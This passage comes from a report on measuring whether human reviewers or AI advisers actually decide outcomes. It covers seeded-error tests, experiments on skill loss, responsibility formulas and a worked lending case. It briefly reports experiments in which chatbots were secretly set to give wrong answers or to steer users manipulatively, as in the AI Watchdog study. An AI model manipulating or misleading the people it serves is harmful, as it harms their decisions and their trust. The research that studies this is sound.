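3. Replace some of the correct recommendations with wrong ones, and rewrite the AI's summary and reasons to match.
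4. Give the same file to different reviewers with wrong advice, correct advice or no advice.
5. Count how many wrong recommendations the reviewers reject, and how many correct ones.

The test needs a comparison group of reviewers who see no advice. Suppose reviewers with advice reject 20 of 50 wrong recommendations, while colleagues without advice get 45 of the same 50 cases right. The wrong advice probably caused about 25 of the 30 failures. If the colleagues had got only 22 right, the difficulty of the cases would explain most of the failures. The test also needs correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

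Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used a similar comparison in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others. Participants who could consult it did so on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time.

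The 79.8% is not a switch rate, because nobody recorded a first judgment. Many of these people would have given the same wrong answer unaided, since it was the tempting one. The comparison with people who worked alone is more informative:

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and correct | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

The chatbot's wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points across all questions, including those on which people never consulted it. If accuracy on those questions was unaffected, it fell by about 27 points on the rest. This is a large effect, but much smaller than one might infer from the 79.8%.

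In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each question whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed its correct answers slightly more often. Money and feedback made them more discerning rather than just more suspicious. Replayed cases could give the lender's reviewers the prompt feedback that they don't get in ordinary work, but an assessor should measure the reviewers' performance before using the cases for training.

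Seeded errors belong in replayed cases because a reviewer who misses one in a live case may harm somebody. If the lender inserted 100 wrong refusals into live work and its reviewers accepted 80, it would turn away 80 creditworthy applicants unless a later check caught the mistakes. False advice would also leave errors in the organisation's records and could teach reviewers to distrust a system that is usually right.

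To make replays look like ordinary work, the lender could change the names and dates and put the files in the normal queue, while blocking any payment or letter that would result. It should tell staff beforehand that some cases will be replays, without saying which. The wrong recommendations should resemble mistakes the system has made or could plausibly make, and each file should contain enough evidence to expose them.

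The frequency of errors in the test also matters, because a reviewer who finds one in every other file will soon become more careful than usual. At the system's actual error rate of 8%, the lender would need 625 replays to include 50 errors. Even then, if reviewers rejected 30 of the 50, their true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 46% and 72%. The lender might accept a somewhat higher error rate in the test to save time, but the test would then probably overstate how often its reviewers catch errors.

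Whoever runs the test should also repeat it after the AI improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model in which better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, much as in Aghion and Tirole's model. Reviewers who caught an unreliable system's mistakes may therefore miss the rarer ones its successor makes.

### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

Real systems sometimes make errors that an assessor would never insert deliberately. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score to help them decide which reports to investigate. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the tool condensed hundreds of pieces of administrative data into one number, and county guidelines strongly encouraged investigating the highest-scoring cases. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the inputs.

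The staff sometimes departed from the scores. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, they could look up the correct information in the county's data systems and take it into account. They also used their experience and outside information to send some low-scoring cases for investigation.

This evidence is older and concerns a simple score, but it comes from professionals making real decisions. Access to the original records probably helped them, so a seeded-error test should give reviewers the same information they have in ordinary work.

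### Removing the AI for a period

A removal test shows whether an organisation could manage without its AI adviser. The organisation hides the AI's recommendations, summaries and rankings from reviewers for a set period, while the system continues to record its recommendations. The assessor measures how long decisions take, how many cases pile up, how often reviewers remain undecided and, where possible, how good the decisions are.

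The lender's committee could test whether its members can still judge an application by removing the AI from a random tenth of the cases. The members do not have time to read every file, but reading this sample would take each of them about five hours a week.

Passing a test without the AI doesn't prove that people make their own decisions when they have it. They may have kept a skill that they rarely use. Failing is stronger evidence that the AI is the real decision maker, because people who cannot decide without it have little basis for overruling it.

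The best-known evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

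A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. They measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
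|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The apparent lasting improvement in the 36.3% figure largely disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and other factors.

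The two studies' findings do not directly contradict each other, because the Polish doctors still had AI for other procedures while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all, and the researchers counted different kinds of growth. Neither study assigned the periods at random, so changes in patients or working conditions could have affected the results of both. Once the Polish doctors could choose whether to use AI, they may also have performed different kinds of procedure without it. Three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures after the AI was removed, so the trial provides limited evidence about them.

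The Norwegian results make a decline as large as the Polish one unlikely in those clinics, but they do not rule out a smaller one. Given this conflict, prolonged use of AI is a reason for an assessor to test people's skills, not proof that they have lost them. An organisation about to introduce an AI adviser should measure its reviewers' performance first, because it cannot easily reconstruct that baseline later. An organisation that already uses one can compare its reviewers with independent experts on the same files.

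### Laboratory deference and professional practice

An assessor cannot take a single rate of deference from published experiments and apply it to every organisation. Shaw and Nave's participants often followed an AI's wrong answers, but *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that AI tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

The two results differ partly because they measure different things. In the chatbot experiment, people followed 79.8% of the wrong answers, while in Wisconsin, seeing the advice raised agreement by 5.6 points. The chatbot's effects on accuracy, a rise of 25 points and a fall of 14, are a fairer comparison, though they are still well above the Wisconsin figure.

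Shaw and Nave's task also differed from a judge's work. They used puzzles designed to mislead, and a wrong answer harmed nobody, whereas a judge has case papers, professional experience and responsibility for the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Laboratory participants may also assume that researchers would not give them a bad tool, while professionals have often seen their own system fail.

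But professional status alone does not protect people much from being swayed by an AI. Lane and colleagues found that experts followed the AI about as much as non-experts did, although they had only two and a half minutes per entry and were not making the final choice of winners. The analysts in the Anthropic trial were also professionals, though they were new to farming.

The evidence from courts may understate the influence of newer systems. The Wisconsin tool produced scores from a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history, and it could not generate arguments for them. A current AI adviser can write a fluent explanation for each recommendation, and the Harvard experiment suggests that this makes people more compliant. Newer systems may also deserve more deference because their advice is better, so the older rates are a poor guide both to how much people defer to newer systems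 and to how much they should.

An assessor should test the organisation's own reviewers on its own cases. If time is short, a good combination is a withheld-advice test on routine cases and a seeded-error replay on consequential ones. If the advice strongly shifts decisions and reviewers also accept most of the seeded errors that colleagues without advice would have avoided, they are probably deferring without enough checking. Reviewers whose decisions shift just as strongly but who reject most of the errors are using the advice with some judgment.

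## Calculating the human share of an outcome

An organisation that has run several of these tests may want a single number for how much its people contribute. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes one. Douer and Meyer were thinking mainly of autonomous weapons, which governments have promised to keep under human control, but their model applies to any system that advises a person. It measures causal responsibility, meaning how much a person's own judgment and actions contribute to an outcome, not legal liability.

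The model calculates the human share of a decision from how well someone could predict that decision if they knew everything the machine had done. The share is zero if they could predict it perfectly, and 100% if knowing what the machine did wouldn't help them at all.

### Entropy and conditional entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. If a lender approves 98% of applications, the entropy of its decisions is only 0.14 bits, because anyone who always guessed "approved" would rarely be wrong. Entropy is the negative of the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability.

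Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once something else is known. Douer and Meyer divide one by the other:

human share = entropy of the outcome once the machine's variables are known ÷ entropy of the outcome

Suppose an AI system recommends approval in half of all cases, and the human departs from 2% of its recommendations, equally in both directions. Half of the final decisions are still approvals, so their entropy is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can be 98% sure of the decision, and the remaining uncertainty is:

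−(0.98 × log₂ 0.98) − (0.02 × log₂ 0.02) ≈ 0.03 + 0.11 = 0.14 bits

The human share is therefore 0.14 ÷ 1, or 0.14. Other rates of departure give these results:

| Recommendations the human departs from | Human share |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 2% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| All | 0 |

A share of 0.14 does not mean that the human decided 14% of the cases, because rare departures from the AI's recommendations are hard to predict and therefore count heavily. The reviewer in the last row always does the opposite of what the AI recommends, and so is as predictable as one who always obeys.

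The lender's committee also scores about 0.14. It changed 20 of 700 recommended approvals and none of 300 recommended refusals, so all of its share comes from the recommended approvals. An assessor should therefore calculate the remaining uncertainty separately for each kind of recommendation before combining the results.

The result also depends on which machine variables the assessor includes. Suppose the AI shows a confidence level with each recommendation, and a reviewer reverses every recommendation below 60%, which is a tenth of them. An assessor who knows only the recommendations would calculate a human share of 0.47. Including the confidence levels would reduce it to zero, because they predict every reversal. Douer and Meyer's full formula includes all the information the machine gathered, its analysis and the action it selected, but many logs record only the action.

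### Random overrides and independent agreement

A higher human share does not necessarily mean better judgment. Suppose a system is right 92% of the time and recommends approval in half of all cases. A reviewer who follows it in all of 1,000 cases gets 920 right and has a share of zero. If she instead rolls a ten-sided die for each case and reverses the recommendation whenever she rolls a one, she corrects eight mistakes and spoils 92 good recommendations on average. She then gets 836 cases right, but her share rises to 0.47.

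The model attributes to the human everything that the machine's variables fail to explain. This includes noise as well as judgment, so even clicking the wrong button by accident raises the score.

The formula can also understate the role of careful people who agree with the AI. A reviewer who reads every file, reaches her own conclusion and agrees with the AI in 998 of 1,000 cases has a share of about 0.02. A colleague who accepts 998 recommendations without opening a file has the same share. The formula counts only what the human adds beyond the machine, so the conclusions they both reached add nothing to the careful reviewer's share.

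*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this overlap as the fraction of the AI's information that is redundant given what the human already knows. For the careful reviewer, nearly all of it may be redundant, in which case the AI adds little even though her human share is close to zero.

### What unaided judgments add

Anna and Ben each override 3% of recommendations. If their cases and overrides are evenly balanced between approvals and refusals, both have a human share of about 0.19, even though Ben often gave up his own view and Anna never did.

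If the organisation has recorded the reviewers' unaided judgments, an assessor can use the same calculation in reverse to measure how much uncertainty about the final decision remains once a reviewer's first judgment is known. For Anna, none remains. For Ben, the figure is 0.84, because his first judgment is a poor guide to his final decision. Douer and Meyer do not propose this calculation, but it uses the same definitions and separates two reviewers whom their measure cannot distinguish. The switch rate, which is 0% for Anna and 90% for Ben, is a simpler way to separate them.

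Unaided judgments can also help identify random overrides. If a reviewer overrides the AI because she disagrees with it, her decision should usually match what she thought before seeing the advice. The die-rolling reviewer's overrides would show no such pattern.

### Predicted, measured and perceived responsibility

Before introducing a system, an organisation can use the model to predict how large the human share would be if people used the advice rationally. The prediction depends mainly on whether the human or the machine is better at telling the two kinds of case apart. In Douer and Meyer's weapons example, the human share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good at this as the human, and is close to zero when it is over three times as good. A person should rely less on a superior machine if its designers' priorities were very different from the person's own, for example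 if the designers cared much more about missed targets than about false alarms.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested such predictions on 60 students. The students judged whether factory items were defective from the length of a rectangle, while a red or green light showed a system's verdict. Half of the students saw rectangles that were easier to tell apart. Each student worked with two systems, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%.

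| Student's ability | System's ability | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

In a second experiment, 30 other students with low ability used two systems with high ability. One system had the same priorities as the students, and their measured share was 43%, again far above the predicted 12%. The other raised many more false alarms to avoid missing defects. The students relied on it much less, as the model predicted, and their share was 85%, compared with a predicted 73%.

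Across the six conditions, the correlation between the predicted and measured averages was 0.98, but correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors, and one prediction was wrong by 34 percentage points. The "measured" share comes from applying the same formula to the students' actual decisions, so the experiments test whether people use advice as the model predicts, not whether the formula captures what they contribute.

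The largest gap shows why a higher human share is not always better. Low-ability students who used the better system trusted their own eyes too much, and would have done better by simply following its light.

The students also rated their own contribution, and their average ratings closely tracked the measured shares. But a further analysis suggested that these ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed.

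Opinions about who was responsible for a decision are a poor substitute for evidence of who influenced it. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people in four studies to read about mistakes in processing bank loans. Participants assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, to a human who had worked with an AI than to one who had worked with another human, although the scenarios gave no reason for the difference.

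### A dairy worker with a share of zero

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and indicates that a full tank is empty, and flushing that tank ruins the milk.

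The operators estimated that 90% of the time they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty. But 99.975% of the alerts were true, so even when an operator suspected a false alarm, there was a 99.8% chance that the tank was empty. Checking it in person delayed production by 15 minutes and cost about 750 shekels, compared with 5,040 for ruining a tank of milk. Ignoring the suspicion had an expected cost of about 11 shekels, so the best policy was always to obey the alert, which gives the operator a share of zero.

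The researchers then asked five employees about a case in which an operator had flushed a full tank. One, also an operator, thought he bore little responsibility, but the other four (the shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker) held him wholly or almost wholly responsible. Five people are too few to show how common such views are, but the example shows that someone can have no causal share in an outcome without being careless.

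The supervisor nevertheless had a point. In the scenario, he had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank normally lasts about four hours. He thought the operator should have called him. The 90% figure describes an operator's memory on an average day and does not include evidence someone nearby could have provided about this tank.

### Measures for a single past event

The entropy formula cannot assess a single disputed decision, because one result does not show how often the person would have decided otherwise. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore proposes two other measures for such cases.

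One method estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the human. It compares the probabilities based on the machine's output alone, on the human's own observations alone, and on both together. The human share is larger when the combined probabilities are closer to those based on the human's observations alone.

The other score measures how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew at the time. The best available action scores 1, and an action with a much lower expected value scores close to 0.

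In an example from Douer and Meyer, a warning system reports a problem. Based on the warning alone, the probability of a real problem is 72%, but the human has seen something that would put it at only 1%. Combining the two gives 8%. The human dismisses the warning, and the problem turns out to be real. Douer and Meyer calculate that the human supplied 79% of the information and that dismissing the warning was fully reasonable, with a score of 1. Someone in that position would be wrong 8% of the time even if they always made the best choice.

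This helps prevent assessors from judging a decision by its result. But the 79% assumes that the person combined the evidence correctly, so it describes what a rational person would have done, not what this person was thinking. The reasonableness score also depends on the units in which the assessor measures costs and benefits. An action worth £1,000 less than the best one scores 0.37 if the assessor works in thousands of pounds, but practically zero if the assessor works in pounds. Anyone using this score should fix the scale in advance and explain the choice.

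### Whether a different act would have changed the outcome

Other models are based on what would have happened if someone had acted differently. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines a person's degree of responsibility as 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that person's act. If a candidate wins 6–5, any of the six supporters could have changed the result by switching sides, so each has a degree of 1. If the vote is 11–0, five others would first have to switch, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

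Suppose the AI wrongly recommends refusing a loan and Ben accepts the recommendation against his own first judgment. He could have prevented the refusal by overriding the AI, so his degree of responsibility is 1. The AI's recommendation also made the difference, because Ben would have granted the loan without it, so its degree is also 1. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on investigating failures in systems of AI agents, points out that these degrees are not shares and need not add up to one.

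Ben can have a degree of 1 for this refusal and a human share of 0.19 over 1,000 cases because the degree depends on what he could have changed, while the share depends on how far his decisions usually depart from those predicted from the AI's output. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) defines a person as responsible if they had an action that would have guaranteed a different outcome, whatever anyone else did. Any reviewer with a working override button meets that definition, even if they had no time to find out when to press it.

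Chockler and Halpern allow for this with a separate measure of blame, which depends on what the person knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle contains live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10.

Another approach is to ask whether people working without the AI would have made the same mistake. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, simulated a system that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays and referred uncertain cases to a doctor. Working alone, the doctor would have avoided 73 of the system's 158 errors and made the other 85. A stronger AI model stood in for the doctor, so these numbers are weak evidence about real hospitals, but the method is useful.

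To calculate the human share of an outcome, an assessor has to find out what would have happened without the advice. Before reporting a result, *AUDITA* reruns an incident with the suspected cause changed. The original reviewers may remember a case, so the assessor should give it to comparable colleagues without the advice, as in a seeded-error test.

### A related score on current AI systems

Douer and Meyer's experiments used a coloured light, whereas a current AI adviser can write a page of reasons. If every explanation is different, each one appears in the log with exactly one decision, so the explanation seems to predict the decision perfectly. The entropy calculation then gives a human share of zero, whatever the reviewer did. Before calculating, the assessor has to sort the explanations into a few categories, and the result will depend on the categories.

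The closest measure tested on current systems is a score for AI-assisted writing. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) defines the human contribution to a text as the share of its information that the person's input accounts for. In practice, the score is high if the person's prompt makes the finished text much easier for a language model to predict.

*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) showed that this score can easily mislead. The researchers asked seven language models to write news articles from a title, then added eight random codes to the request and told the models to copy them into the text. The codes contributed nothing to the articles, but they raised the average human score by 13 to 27 points, depending on the model. The codes have much the same effect as the reviewer's die, because both scores rise with added information,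 whether or not it is useful.

The score also depended on which records the evaluator had. With one model, the same articles averaged 85% human when the evaluator saw the full prompt, and 15% when the codes were missing from the record. Amin and colleagues add that a prompt may itself have come from another AI system, which would not show up in the transcript. The same problem applies to loan decisions. If a reviewer asks a second chatbot about each case and overrides the official system whenever the chatbot's answer differs, Douer and Meyer's formula will count the chatbot's influence as the human's.

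### When the number is fit to report

The entropy measure assumes that the people and the system behave the same way throughout the period, that the mix of cases stays constant, and that the records are good enough to estimate how often each combination of advice and decision occurs. Douer and Meyer advise treating the result with caution if these conditions do not hold, and checking how much it changes under different assumptions.

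Calculating the human share across different periods can give a figure that is accurate for none of them. Suppose a committee overrides 10% of recommendations for six months, then stops checking and overrides none for the next six. The committee's share falls from 0.47 to zero, but its share for the whole year is 0.29. The assessor should calculate the share separately for each period, software version and reviewer, as long as there are enough cases.

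Small numbers of overrides also leave a wide margin of error. With 20 overrides in 1,000 evenly balanced cases, the share is 0.14, but the true value could plausibly be from about 0.10 to 0.20. If every case has the same outcome, the share is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

The number is fit to report if:

- the AI's outputs and the final decisions fall into a few clear categories;
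- the log includes everything from the AI that the reviewers saw;
- conditions stayed stable, and the report gives a range as well as a single figure;
- unaided judgments or seeded errors show whether the overrides reflect real judgment.

Even then, the human share is better for comparing similar groups of reviewers than for judging a single group, and nobody should use it to divide blame for a particular decision. If the lender cannot meet these conditions, it should report the counts instead. "The committee changed 20 of 1,000 recommendations, all from approval to refusal" is more informative than a human share of 0.14 and much harder to misread.

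## Reaching a finding and acting on it: a worked case

A second hypothetical lender, which makes personal loans in the UK, says that people make all its lending decisions. Its AI system recommends approving or refusing each application, and one of five committee members then decides. Between July and September 2026, the committee decided 1,200 applications and overrode the system on 36 of them.

An assessor gathered two more kinds of evidence. For a random 200 of the 1,200 applications, members recorded a decision before the software displayed its recommendation. Their decisions differed from the recommendation in 40 cases, and they kept their own view in six of those. Members also worked through a set of replayed cases, 30 of which contained a deliberately wrong recommendation, and caught four of the errors.

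In an experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people followed the same two steps, judging loan applicants from eleven features, such as income, before seeing an AI system's advice. In a trial with 70 doctors, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025) instructed an AI system to analyse each medical case before considering the doctor's answer, but saw signs that the answer had influenced it anyway. The lender's software should therefore finalise its recommendation before it receives the member's first decision. Otherwise the recommendation may shift towards the member's view, and the log will then show too few disagreements.

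### The three rates

The assessor calculated a 95% confidence interval for each rate, which is a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. Wilson's method suits small samples and rates close to 0 or 100%. If *x* of *n* cases count, *p* is *x* ÷ *n* and *z* is 1.96, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The assessor also separated the cases by what the system had recommended.

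| Measure | All cases | System recommended granting | System recommended refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 36 of 1,200: 3% (2.2–4.1%) | 36 of 720: 5% (3.6–6.8%) | 0 of 480: 0% (0–0.8%) |
| Switch rate | 34 of 40: 85% (71–93%) | 6 of 12: 50% (25–75%) | 28 of 28: 100% (88–100%) |
| Catch rate | 4 of 30: 13% (5–30%) | 4 of 15: 27% (11–52%) | 0 of 15: 0% (0–20%) |

The override rate comes from a full count, so it is exactly 3% for this quarter. Its interval matters only for judging the committee's longer-term habits. Like Anna's and Ben's 3%, the rate does not measure how often members gave up their own view.

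Members first disagreed with the system in 40 of the 200 sampled cases, and switched to its advice in 34 of those 40, a switch rate of 85%. The advice therefore reversed their first decision in 17% of the sample. Over the whole quarter, that would be about 200 applications, and plausibly between 150 and 270.

It would help to know how sure the members were of their first answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 first answers that differed from an AI system's and found that confident people were less likely to switch (odds ratio 0.58). If the lender's members were guessing in most of the 34 cases, they gave up little by switching. If they had said they were very sure, the system influences them more than the switch rate alone suggests.

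The catch rate shows whether members can tell when they should not follow the advice. Five colleagues who saw the same 30 files without advice decided 24 of them correctly, so the wrong advice probably caused about 20 of the committee's 26 failures. Real professionals have done almost as badly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

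*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a smaller effect when it compared people who checked debt-collection cases with and without AI help. Those with help tended to miss slightly more of the AI's errors than those without.

All these intervals treat the cases as independent. If one of the five members handled half of the 40 disagreements, the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals show, so the assessor should also look at each member's results.

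### Grading approvals and refusals separately

The assessor wrote down four possible grades before seeing the results:

- Humans decide: members keep their own view in most disagreements and catch most seeded errors.
- Shared: members clearly change some results on their own judgment and clearly give way in others, but neither side dominates.
- AI decides: members give way in most disagreements and miss most seeded errors.
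- Cannot tell: the records are too thin, or the tests too small, to support any other grade.

"Most" means that the whole confidence interval lies on one side of 50%. This threshold is a convention, and an assessor might set a stricter one for decisions that could do more harm. The assessor should also check that unaided colleagues can catch the seeded errors, as they could in this case.

For all cases together, the grade would be "AI decides", because the switch rate is at least 71% and the catch rate at most 30%. But the rates differ greatly depending on what the system recommended. When it recommended refusing a loan, members never overrode it, gave way in all 28 disagreements and caught none of the 15 errors. The grade for refusals is therefore "AI decides".

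When the system recommended granting a loan, members kept their own view in half of the disagreements and changed 36 results. Both intervals include 50%, so the grade for approvals is "shared". The assessor would need more cases to say whose share is larger.

A decision process can be graded "shared" and still produce bad decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most overrides by human lenders are either no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. A few lenders do beat the model, but nobody has found a reliable way to identify them beforehand. All 36 of the committee's overrides turned an approval into a refusal, so the assessor should check who those applicants were and whether the reasons for refusing them are sound.

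### Where the legal tests disagree

The log also shows that, outside the sample, members opened the supporting documents for 570 of the 600 applications the system recommended granting, but for only 40 of the 400 it recommended refusing. Members confirmed that they had not read the unopened documents anywhere else. Nobody opened the documents in 390 of the 1,200 total cases, which include the 200 sampled cases that members had to read.

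The table applies the two company-law readings as if the system were a person, along with the UK standard of meaningful human involvement.

| Cases | *Deverell*, read broadly | *Buzzle* | UK standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 690 recommended approvals, documents opened | AI decides | Humans decide | Human decision |
| 120 recommended refusals, documents opened | AI decides | Probably AI decides | Uncertain |
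| 390 cases, documents not opened | AI decides | AI decides | Solely automated |

The three tests disagree most about the approvals. Members followed about 95% of these recommendations after thinking about them. That thought is irrelevant on a broad reading of *Deverell* but matters under *Buzzle*, and the members' overrides suggest that they treated the advice as one factor among several. The UK standard also favours the committee, because a member with authority to refuse the loan considered each applicant's file.

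Occasional overrides would not rule out a finding under *Buzzle* if the rest of the evidence pointed to control. These 36 overrides help the committee because they are consistent with the other evidence about approvals, including the disagreements in which members did not change their position.

The 120 refusals where members opened the file are harder to judge. Under *Buzzle*, the question is whether members found the system's case convincing or took its recommendation as reason enough. In the replays, they accepted all 15 wrong refusals even though the files contained evidence that the refusals were wrong, which suggests that the recommendation was enough. A data protection regulator would look at each applicant's case. It might accept that a member had made the decision if she read the file and changed her mind for a good reason, but not if she changed it only because the system disagreed.

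The lender's legal position is clearest for the 390 unread cases. Of these, 360 are automatic refusals of credit, so they need the safeguards for automated decisions. The other 30 are approvals. The ICO's draft advises organisations to apply the safeguards to all decisions unless they can accurately separate the people who will be significantly affected from those who won't.

### Changing one fact

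Suppose that in each of the 28 disagreements over a refusal, the committee member had written her own explanation before seeing an AI draft, and had named a specific fact she had missed, such as an undeclared debt. This would be good evidence that the advice had persuaded her. The answer under *Buzzle* could change to "humans decide" for the refusals whose files members opened, and the UK standard would probably treat those decisions as human. The answer under the broad reading of *Deverell* would stay the same. The explanations would also not be evidence of human judgment in the 360 refusals that nobody read, so the overall grade for refusals would still be "AI decides".

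Reasons that only repeated the system's summary would change nothing.

Suppose instead that the system is far more accurate and is right 90% of the time, so it makes 120 errors in 1,200 cases. Schoeffer and colleagues show that the system's accuracy and the agreement rate together set limits on how accurate the final decisions can be. With 36 overrides, the committee's final accuracy must be between 87%, if every override reverses a correct recommendation, and 93%, if every override corrects an error.

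If the system is right 99% of the time, it makes 12 errors, so at least 24 of the committee's 36 overrides must be mistakes. Even if the committee catches every error, its overrides reduce accuracy from 99% to 98%. In general, if reviewers agree with a system less than (2*a* − 100)% of the time, where *a* is the system's accuracy in per cent, the final decisions are certain to be less accurate than the system's own.

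A more accurate system gives the committee a better reason to defer, but it does not turn the system's decisions into the committee's. Greater accuracy would not change the grade for refusals or the result under the UK standard. The answer under *Buzzle* could change if the committee had studied the system's accuracy, adopted a policy of following the system, and still reviewed that policy and could revoke it. The choice of remedy would change most, because asking members to override more often would probably harm applicants.

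If the assessor had only the record of recommendations and final decisions, without the sample, the replays or the log of opened documents, the grade would be "cannot tell" for both approvals and refusals.

### Whether prompts to think restore judgment

A lender whose AI is making the decisions can either restore human judgment or accept automation and add the safeguards, the same choice that the law firm Keystone Law describes for employers.

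Requiring members to record their own judgment first is an obvious way to restore human involvement, and the sample of 200 was in effect a small trial of it, with discouraging results. Members overrode 5% of recommended approvals and no refusals, both inside and outside the sample. Recording their own decision made them read the file, but it did not make them act on their judgment.

Research on this remedy is mixed. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it along with other "cognitive forcing functions", designs that interrupt quick judgments and make people think. The experiment, with 199 online workers, compared three such designs with two simpler ones that only explained the AI's advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), forcing reduced overreliance, but people tended to find the most effective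 designs frustrating or cumbersome.

A more recent trial by Everett and colleagues was less encouraging. Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis scored 82% on difficult diagnostic cases, and those who saw it first scored 85%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the doctors who saw the analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by about 9 points. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources alone. A first answer is still valuable as a measurement, but this trial gives no reason to expect it to make the final answer more accurate.

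*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative techniques. People with no protection followed its steering 72% of the time. A brief warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 54%. For example, half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that was both more expensive and lower rated, compared with 13% of those who saw the brief warning. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed the steering 63% of the time, which was not significantly different from the unprotected group.

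The experiment had only 30 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the written response, and nobody had to pay for the bad hotel. The result is still a good reason to test a form before making every reviewer fill it in. *Who Does What?* notes that some studies have even found that forcing functions make automation bias worse.

The wording of warnings may matter too. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told participants in a medical experiment how often an AI system was wrong, and found that emphasising the risk of error helped. The lender could tell its members that the system gets one case in ten wrong, instead of saying it is 90% accurate.

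### Whether people and AI do better together

Even if these prompts work, more human judgment may not produce better decisions. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

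*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combining a human with an AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was the better of the two, and lowered it by 0.54 when the AI was better. People presumably knew when to ignore a weaker adviser, but often overruled a stronger one by mistake. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that human-AI teams performed worse when making decisions and better when creating content, and that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall effect.

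Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments, all involving generative AI. Across 420 papers, teams of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Better AI has not closed this gap and may be one reason it persists, since people have less to add to a stronger system.

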